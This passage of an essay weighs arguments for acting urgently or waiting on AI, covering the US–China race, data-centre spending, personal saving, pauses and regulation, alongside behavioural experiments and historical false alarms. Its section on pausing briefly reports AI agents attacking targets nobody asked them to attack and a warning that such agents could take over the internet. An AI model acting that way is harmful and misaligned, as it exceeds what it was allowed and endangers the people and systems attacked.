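3. No cheap step would keep the chance open.
4. Committing does more good than the options it closes.

A high risk that an opportunity will lapse is not enough to justify committing now. Suppose that, for the commitment that gains or loses 250 and the study that is right 80 per cent of the time, the opportunity has a 30 per cent probability of lapsing within the year. Waiting is then worth 83, less than the 100 from committing now. But if paying 10 to reserve the site cuts that probability to 5 per cent, waiting is worth 103, more than committing now. And if committing uses up money that would bring 120 elsewhere, the decision-maker should not commit at all.

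A reader can test an argument for hurrying by asking:

1. What exactly lapses, and for whom? A "closing window" may be a market, a lead over a rival, a political mood or the ability to turn back, and each closes at its own speed.
2. Does the speaker use a range of dates or a single one? Someone certain that the event is 12 years away would feel free to wait for 11, but a median of 12 years implies a 5.6 per cent chance this year.
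3. What would a year's waiting teach, and what would it cost to hold the chance open for that year?
4. Does the speaker count the costs of acting and of not acting on the same terms? It is easy to compare the worst result of waiting with the average result of acting.
5. Would the argument have applied equally a year ago?
6. What would show that it is wrong, and by when?

An argument that there is no time to wait may be right even if it applied equally a year ago, because an opportunity can have the same risk of closing every year for decades. But each year the opportunity stays open makes a high risk less credible, just as each year without the event makes short forecasts of it less credible. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 60 and 5 per cent equally likely should put only 7 per cent on the higher one if the opportunity is still open after three years, provided she would have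 noticed it closing.

### Racing China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Congressman Brian Babin wants America to do "whatever it takes".

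None of these remarks explains why coming second would be final. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes an explanation from Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven military systems. Brose says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But he says better AI helps to build better AI, so for a country that has fallen behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

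On this account, the American lead could lapse, but it does not seem to be lapsing now. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. He used to think China was better placed in the long run but has changed his mind, partly because the computing gap keeps widening and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

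If both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed, a slowdown would use up the lead as follows:

| American pace, compared with China's | A six-month lead lasts | A nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 36 months |

These figures assume that China's pace doesn't depend on what American developers do. Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distilling American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November would use up less than a quarter of the lead even if every American developer matched it.

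If Brose is right that better AI lets a leader pull away, gaps should grow as AI does more of the research. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months, so a gap of six to nine months now may support his claim. It may also reflect China's shortage of chips. Comparing American companies with similar access to chips would help separate the two explanations, because a shortage in China could not explain a widening gap between them.

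Bessent and Brose compare the worst result of slowing down with an ordinary result of racing, when they should compare it with the worst result of racing, the shared ruin in Tan's model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

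A slowdown that the United States and China could both verify would have fewer drawbacks than either racing or stopping alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing development, but the reactions were discouraging. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the idea an American containment strategy and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The same month, however, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands makes any American slowdown conditional on China showing restraint too.

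The race argument is a sound reason for one side not to halt alone for longer than its lead. It does little to justify rejecting outside testing, a delay of weeks or a moderately slower pace, and it does not support doing "whatever it takes".

### Spending too little on AI

In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here" (quoted in *AI Capex Arms Race*). The company's president, Ruth Porat, made the same case in an October 2026 interview: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

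The argument is strongest for a rich company that builds its own data centres, because construction takes years and the company can use spare capacity later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that in the worst case his company would slow construction and "grow into what we build", according to *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025).

A company that grows into its spare capacity still pays for the time that capacity sits idle. *AI Capex Arms Race* spreads $175 billion of Alphabet's spending over five years, or $35 billion a year of lost value, and adds a 10 per cent cost of capital. A dollar of capacity that sits idle for a year therefore costs about 30 cents. An extra dollar is worth spending if the chance that customers will need the capacity, times the profit the company would otherwise miss, is more than the chance that they won't, times 30 cents. If the chance of need is 70 per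 cent, the missed profit has to be more than about 13 cents. If it is 30 per cent, the missed profit has to be more than 70 cents. Pichai's claim therefore depends on how likely customers are to need the capacity and how much profit the company would miss without it.

So far the demand has come. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose 82 per cent to $24.8 billion and its cloud profit more than tripled. In October, Porat said the company was still short of capacity. Pichai's argument therefore looks right about the 2024 spending.

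But the argument would support any amount of spending, since it sets no limit. Alphabet is spending roughly $200 billion in 2026 and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. In the second quarter, its free cash flow was negative for the first time in its more than 20 years as a public company. Each additional dollar is less likely to pay for something customers will buy, and it leaves the company less able to absorb a mistake.

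Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, expects the boom to end up destroying a massive amount of capital as cheaper Chinese models take customers. Porat replied that it is illogical to doubt the returns when demand exceeds capacity. But a company can sell all its capacity and still lose money. Full data centres show that customers want more computing at today's prices, while Wood is worried about future prices. Knowing what price customers accept in long contracts once more capacity opens, and whether they pay from revenue or from investors' money, would help settle the dispute.

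Pichai also limited his claim to "us", meaning Alphabet. Dunham (2026), in *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing*, reports that most chief executives in a Cisco survey fear underinvesting in AI. Few of them have Alphabet's cash, so Amodei's fear of bankruptcy, which Fortune (2026) reports, is a better guide for them. A company that only uses AI loses very little by waiting, because it can subscribe when it needs to.

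### Building up capital while labour still pays

Financial Samurai, a personal finance site, describes a growing urgency to escape a coming underclass "before the door closes for good", and recommends owning as many appreciating assets as possible. *The Permanent Underclass* explains the fear. Wages are now the main way people move up, so if AI makes labour worthless, everyone will stay in the class they are already in.

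Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make the most careful version of the claim, in a paper that *Escape the Permanent Underclass* quotes. They argue that once AI can truly substitute for labour, almost everything will eventually belong to "those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs", or to their heirs, unless there is a global and highly progressive tax on capital. People who repeat the argument often leave out that condition.

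People would permanently lose the ability to turn wages into wealth. But a worker who saves hard for five years will not become one of the wealthiest people in the world. The more useful question for her is how much her savings would help if her wages fell, which depends on the kind of future that follows.

Savings matter most if wages collapse, property rights survive and governments do not share out the gains. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that if machines can replace everyone, neither property nor shares in AI companies will protect their owners, even billionaires. *Against the Permanent Underclass* expects returns on capital to rise sharply but doubts that its owners could become a permanent elite. By contrast, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects the common claim that money won't matter, and points out that capital includes factories and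 data centres as well as money.

Suppose a person earns 50,000 a year and expects as many years before the event as after it. As in the earlier example, a given percentage change in income matters equally to her at any level, and interest exactly makes up for waiting. She sees three possibilities:

- an 80 per cent chance that her income stays at 50,000, because wages hold up or the government replaces them
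- a 15 per cent chance that it falls to 10,000 and she can draw on her savings
- a 5 per cent chance that her savings become worthless

She should then save about 6,700 a year, or 13 per cent of her income. If the chance of needing her savings were 30 per cent and the chance of a steady income 65 per cent, she should save about 10,600, or 21 per cent. If her income were certain to stay steady, she would save nothing in this model, so all of her saving is due to the fear of AI.

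That is a good reason to save more, but not to leave university or borrow money to buy shares, which are harder to reverse.

The argument would have applied three years ago, and anyone who followed it did well. Financial Samurai notes that the main index of American shares rose roughly 80 per cent in that time. But that rise means someone who buys now pays more for the same companies. Better evidence that there is no time to wait would be falling pay in the jobs that AI does well, while governments did nothing to replace the lost income. Labour's share of national income is a less useful sign, because if total output grew fast enough, wages could rise even as that share fell almost to zero.

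### Pausing now or never

*Stop AI Now* compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see, and calls for braking "now, while we still can". It argues against waiting because governments would need a long time to agree on a stop, and because stopping gets harder every day as companies grow richer, chips multiply and more of society comes to depend on AI.

These reasons concern different rates: how fast the danger arrives and how fast people lose the ability to stop. Suppose the United States and China would need two years to negotiate and enforce a stop. If the yearly chance of the event is 5.6 per cent, the chance that it comes first is 11 per cent if they start now and 16 per cent if they start a year later. If the yearly chance is 31 per cent, the figures are 52 and 67 per cent. A year's delay therefore adds 5 percentage points to the risk in the first case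 and 15 in the second.

This is a strong case for starting inspections and drafting a treaty now, which would cost little and commit nobody to stopping. The case for stopping now also needs evidence that the ability to stop is disappearing.

In October 2023, *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023) made a similar call, describing a global stop as "our only reasonable hope". It cited OpenAI's view that superintelligence could arrive this decade. The decade has not ended, so later events have not refuted that timeline. Nor have they shown that the chance to stop was about to vanish. The industry is larger now, but in September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all asked it to slow down.

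In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to behave in the ways that worry researchers, so developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting until now has made a slowdown more valuable.

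Amodei's case for urgency does better on the question about a year ago, because he can say what changed. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a group of AI agents also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet, so by September 2027 people should be able to judge whether he was too pessimistic. But he wants a slower pace and opposes a halt.

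"Never" is the weakest part of the argument for a pause. *Stop AI Now* itself warns that a pause by one country lasts only months or a few years, so pausing at once does not ensure safety either. To judge whether a pause is becoming harder to enforce, governments could track how many developers can train the most capable models, how cheap that training is becoming and whether inspectors could find it. If training is quickly becoming more widespread, cheaper and harder to detect, stopping now becomes much more urgent. If inspection is improving faster than training is spreading, there is more time than the train comparison suggests.

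### Spending "almost unlimited" sums

Winter and Bullock defend "almost unlimited" spending on regulatory capacity by arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of success would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $1,000 trillion more than a bad one, which is somewhat less than ten years of the world's output. A $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of working would pay for itself in expectation if success raised the probability of a good transition by just 0.002 percentage points. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it would have to raise that probability by 2 percentage points, which is a large effect for one programme.

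The argument wrongly assumes that a measure which doesn't help does no harm. An agency that collects developers' secrets, for example, might lose them to a rival. Very high stakes also make mistakes more damaging. If a programme has a 5 per cent chance of improving the odds and a 6 per cent chance of worsening them by the same amount, it does harm on average, however little it costs.

Winter and Bullock tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures. When other scholars use this kind of reasoning to support strict regulation, arguing that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit, Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not lower the risk. The same objection applies to their own argument, since a large prize is no evidence that a particular programme makes it more likely.

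Their case for starting early rests on lead time and doesn't need this arithmetic. The same case could have been made a year ago, but that doesn't weaken it, because the lead time was the same then. They also say that a plateau in AI progress would prove the measures unnecessary. Evidence on whether capacity is worth buying should come from the incident reports that developers make under the California and New York laws. If those reports never change what officials do, governments should find out why before paying for more capacity.

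### Arguments for waiting

The same questions expose errors in arguments for waiting, and the errors tend to mirror those in arguments for haste:

| Question | Error in arguing for haste | Error in arguing for delay |
|---|---|---|
| What lapses? | Treating this chance as the last one | Assuming that the chance will always be there |
| Which dates? | Planning only for the earliest | Planning only for the latest, or for none |
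| Are the costs on the same terms? | Counting the harm from waiting but not from acting | Treating inaction as free |
| Did it apply a year ago? | "Now or never", every year | "Too early to say", every year |
| What would show it wrong? | Nothing, because the disaster is still on its way | Nothing, because no incident is serious enough |

One argument is that governments can always regulate later, when they know what they are regulating. As Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* puts it, "Regulating what hasn't been built yet is backwards thinking." This is sound for detailed rules. Winter and Bullock agree that strict rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, but they think rules become necessary once development is under way.

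A government cannot always pass an effective law later. For a government that expects a year's study to be right 80 per cent of the time, waiting makes sense only if a law has at least an 84 per cent chance of still doing its job afterwards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that significant safety laws are unlikely before a major incident, so "later" may mean "after a disaster". The argument for waiting then depends on people being able to recover from the first disaster and on officials writing a good law in a hurry.

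The argument for waiting until a system exists before considering rules can also be made at any time. In 2023 it applied to AI agents that could attack other companies' computers, because nobody had built them. Developers have since built them, and the argument now applies to whatever they build next. If lawmakers accept it every time, their rules will always lag behind the newest systems. To avoid this, those who want to wait should say which ability or incident would make them support a law, and how long the law would take to pass.

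A different argument for waiting is that developers should keep building until the danger is clearer. *Stop AI Now* reports that this view is common among people who work on AI safety. Some simply want the benefits for as long as possible. Others argue, with better reason, that advanced models are more useful to study and can help with safety research. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports this second argument, at least for the years since 2023.

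*Stop AI Now* objects that the plan works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it and prevent anyone from removing the means of stopping. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the plan has a 51 per cent chance of working. Because the loss would be permanent, people would have to learn a great deal by waiting to justify those odds. Research on how soon developers can detect dangerous behaviour and how quickly they act on it would show whether 80 per cent is too high or too low.

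Clearer evidence also does not produce agreement by itself. The attack by AI agents was the kind of warning that people who favour waiting say they are waiting for. It helped convince Amodei that development must slow down. Weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), the president said such warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were describing things that would not happen.

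## Whether urgency arguments go wrong systematically

President Trump's claim that warnings about AI are exaggerated was about one group of speakers. Many people suspect more broadly that anyone who says time is running out is probably wrong. That suspicion would be useful if arguments for urgency tended to overstate it across many speakers and subjects, and if they were wrong more often than arguments for waiting.

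A warning can be justified even if the event never happens. Suppose hurrying costs $5 and prevents a loss of $100. Hurrying is then worthwhile if the chance of the loss is otherwise above 5 per cent. Someone who urges haste whenever the risk is 10 per cent gives good advice, yet about nine in ten of her warnings will look like false alarms. To show that she exaggerates, a critic would have to compare the probabilities she gave with what happened. Few people who argue about timing give probabilities, so the best data come from experiments on how people choose when nobody is arguing with them.

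### Investing too early

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, offered people an investment whose value rose and fell at random. Investing had a fixed, unrecoverable cost, and the opportunity could expire at any moment. As in the McDonald and Siegel model, the best plan was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin. Of the experiment's four versions, one had a low margin, two had medium margins and one had a high margin.

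People invested at about the right value in the version of the experiment where the best margin was low. In the other three versions they invested too early, although they waited for higher values where the theory recommended it. By the last 20 rounds they were close to the best values. Yavas and Sirmans found in 2005 that students invested too early in a simpler experiment, and Anderson and colleagues found the same in students who played without rivals.

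This result is the best evidence that people tend to commit too early, but it has two limits. First, it may reflect a rule of thumb more than impatience. Someone who demands the same moderate margin everywhere will invest too early when the best margin is high and too late when it is low, and most versions of the experiment used margins at which this rule leads to investing too early. Second, practice reduced the error, but a student choosing one degree or a parliament writing its first AI law doesn't get that practice. A company that builds a data centre every year gets more, but it waits years to learn whether each one was profitable.

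### The pull of a deadline

A deadline can draw people to a task even when it should not affect their choice. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) asked people to choose which of two product reviews to write (124 people took part in the laboratory sessions, according to the Press Herald). One review earned three chocolates and the other five, and almost everyone chose five. When the researchers told another group that the three-chocolate review was due within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours, 31 per cent chose the three-chocolate review.

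Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, adds that the false deadline had a stronger effect on people who considered themselves busy. The effect shrank when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs as they chose. So a speaker who mentions a deadline but not what is at stake may persuade some listeners who would otherwise choose better, and listeners can counter this by asking about the payoff. Still, more than two-thirds of people ignored the false deadline, and the others lost only two chocolates.

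Ercolano also describes experiments in which Zhu and other colleagues gave people distant deadlines for tasks such as planning for retirement. People took the distant deadline as a sign that the task was hard, which can lead them to put it off or give up. A distant date for transformative AI might discourage preparation in the same way, though the experiments were not about AI.

People may give deadlines too little weight when missing them has real consequences. Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, had 239 Americans play a game with six tasks a round. Each task had a deadline and a point value, and there was never time to do them all. Players who picked tasks one at a time favoured the valuable ones so strongly that they missed deadlines and scored less than they could have. Players who arranged the whole list first came close to the best possible score.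 In a second experiment with 483 people, players again gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines.

Wu's finding is compatible with the earlier one, although Wu presents it as contrary. The chocolate deadline was harmless because people had time to finish either review, whereas players in Wu's game lost points if they missed a deadline. People may overreact to deadlines that don't matter and underreact to those that do. Such misjudgements would not favour haste or delay in general.

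### Paying too much to keep options open

The opposite mistake to investing too early is giving up too much to avoid choosing. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested for this mistake using a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Clicking inside a room earned a few cents on average, and moving to another room used up a click. The doors stayed open for some players, but for others an unused door shrank with every click elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks unless the player clicked on it to restore it.

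| Version of the game | Players in the experiment | Moves when doors stayed open | Moves when unused doors vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms paid the same on average, but players had to find this out | 157 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Players practised first, and some also paid cash to move | 86 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| One room paid better than the others | 91 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

In the first version, the best plan was to stay in one room. Players whose doors stayed open gave up 8 per cent of what they could have earned, and those whose doors could vanish gave up 14 per cent. Some of that loss came from learning about the rooms. But in another experiment with 105 players, the threat of vanishing doors still made people move more, even after the researchers told them that all the rooms paid the same on average.

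In the last version, Shin and Ariely also let some players reopen a vanished door for free. Those players had no reason to protect a door, yet they moved 10.4 times, compared with 12.8 for players who could lose doors for good and 6.1 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike watching an option disappear, even when they would lose no flexibility.

Telling someone that an opportunity is about to disappear may therefore lead her to commit too early or to pay too much to keep the option open. Reserving a site or hiring inspectors to gain time makes sense only if the option is worth its price. A government that pays to keep every possible AI policy available could be making the same mistake as the players who kept running back to doors they didn't need.

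All these experiments had small stakes, and well-known findings about time pressure have not always held up. In 2026, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* in *Psychological Science* failed to reproduce a study by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch on how deadlines affect procrastination. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 21 laboratories tested 3,596 people and did not find the overall effect of time pressure on cooperation that an earlier study had reported. Neither replication concerns the experiments described here, but together they are a reason not to infer a general rule about how people act in haste from a few of those experiments.

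### Who says there is a race

In AI policy, the most studied urgency argument is the claim that the United States is racing China. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned early that talk of a race carried its own risks, and that an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, that China's strategy is about long-term development and that the companies racing to build AGI are American.

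Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the evidence for this view. China's main AI plan concentrates on getting AI used across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Chan, a China expert who testified to a US House committee, said that some Chinese companies talk about AGI but that policymakers and the industry as a whole are running several different races.

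A government would not put a secret programme in a published plan, so the lack of concentrated computing is stronger evidence than the plan's wording. Still, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a policy research group, told a hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher." He was talking about who has the best models and infrastructure. Both views can be right if the US and China are competing hard in AI but only some American companies are trying to reach AGI first.

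The claim could also become true because people believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. An urgency argument that is wrong when first made can therefore become right a few years later.

### Who gains from haste, and who from delay

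Many people who say there is a race would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

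People also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Transformer describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei using the danger from China to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Appealing to the race therefore does little to settle whether to restrict chip exports.

A speaker can use the claim that the US is racing China on AI to argue for both haste and delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians invoke the race to argue for light regulation, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without European-style rules. This is an argument for building AI urgently and for waiting to regulate it. If there turned out to be no race, both parts of the argument would lose their support, so the error would not be one of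 haste alone.

Delay also benefits companies that expect costly rules, and a pause by the leading developers benefits those behind them. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months and registered his own AI company, xAI. Charities that work on AI risk find it easier to raise money when donors think time is short. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Its article also draws on a paper the writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

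Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, chipmakers benefit when people believe that demand for chips is growing, and demand is growing.

Several researchers have analysed policy texts more systematically:

- *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) counts the evidence that people cite in public comments to regulators. Businesses cited less of every type than other commenters, apart from individuals who gave little information, and relied mostly on websites.
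- *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries, and several senators then linked unrestrained AI development with American values.
- Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifestos, one each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster development and critics of AI's present harms. They argue that each treats the future as largely settled, which narrows the policies that readers will consider.

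These studies show that people often use urgency and rivalry to argue about AI, and that businesses offer regulators relatively little evidence. They do not show that urgent claims are wrong more often than others. *Honest Brokers* does not record which policies a comment supports, and three manifestos are too few to represent three movements. To find a systematic error, researchers would have to code claims for and against waiting in the same set of documents, then compare both with what happened.

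### Past claims that time was running out

Historical cases are useful because their outcomes are known. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, so the fear was reasonable, and it helped start the American project. But Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

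The scientists were wrong to believe they were in a close race with Germany, but given what they knew in 1939, starting was probably right. A small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb would have justified a large expense. The clearer failure came later, when the reason for haste disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. Nobody had agreed in advance what news about Germany would lead them to stop or reconsider.

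The missile gap was a worse mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, made the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

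In the late 1990s telephone companies rushed to lay fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The figure came from a subsidiary of WorldCom, one of the companies selling network capacity. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory found at the time that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow eightfold at that rate, compared with almost 2,000-fold if it doubled every 100 days. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the new fibre, and WorldCom and Global Crossing had gone bankrupt. Later owners bought the cables cheaply and filled many of them, so the country lost less than the investors did.

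Waiting has failed just as badly. In early 2020 Covid-19 infections in Britain were doubling every few days while the government delayed a lockdown, partly because some officials feared that people would tire of restrictions imposed too soon. The lockdown began on 23 March. In 2025 Britain's official inquiry concluded from modelling that starting a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by about 48 per cent, or 23,000.

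The swine flu outbreak of 1976 would support the opposite lesson. After a new strain killed an American soldier, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It stopped in December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and about 450 of those vaccinated developed a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In 2020, someone could have cited this episode to argue for waiting, and people who remember 2020 will want to hurry in the next outbreak.

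### Why a few cases cannot settle it

People remember the cases where hurrying or waiting ended badly, and forget those where a company hurried and succeeded or waited and lost nothing. When urgent action prevents a problem, the warning can also look like a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars to stop computers from failing when the date changed, and few failed. Some countries that spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that part of the money was wasted, but nobody knows how much.

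Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made a more careful attempt in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases in health and environmental policy that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four actually were, including the 1976 swine flu programme. In many of the others the danger was real or still uncertain. Their result counts against the idea that warnings usually prove wrong. But it depends on their definition of a false alarm, and it covers only hazards, while the German bomb, the missile gap and the telephone companies' mistakes involved races or markets.

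The number of cases matters too. Suppose people say a window has an even chance of closing when the true chance is one in four. If researchers checked ten such claims, they would expect two or three windows to have closed. But three or fewer would close 17 per cent of the time even if the chance really were even, so that result would not show that people exaggerate. With 40 claims, researchers would expect ten windows to have closed, and if the chance were even, ten or fewer would close only about once in a thousand tries.

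The claims would also have to be independent, but most urgent claims about AI concern the same event. Hundreds of people will turn out to be right or wrong together, depending on whether transformative AI arrives soon, so researchers will learn about little more than one case.

The evidence supports some narrow conclusions. People who invest alone often invest too early until they have practised, a meaningless deadline can distract some people from what they stand to gain, and the loudest claims of an AI race often come from people who would profit from one. This doesn't justify discounting urgency arguments as a class, because people also neglect real deadlines and give up too much to keep options open, and nobody has counted how often arguments for waiting fail.

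Smaller claims with dates would provide a better record, such as Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet or a government's assurance that it can still regulate next year. If someone recorded such warnings and assurances, with the probability each speaker gave, researchers could start to compare their accuracy within a few years.
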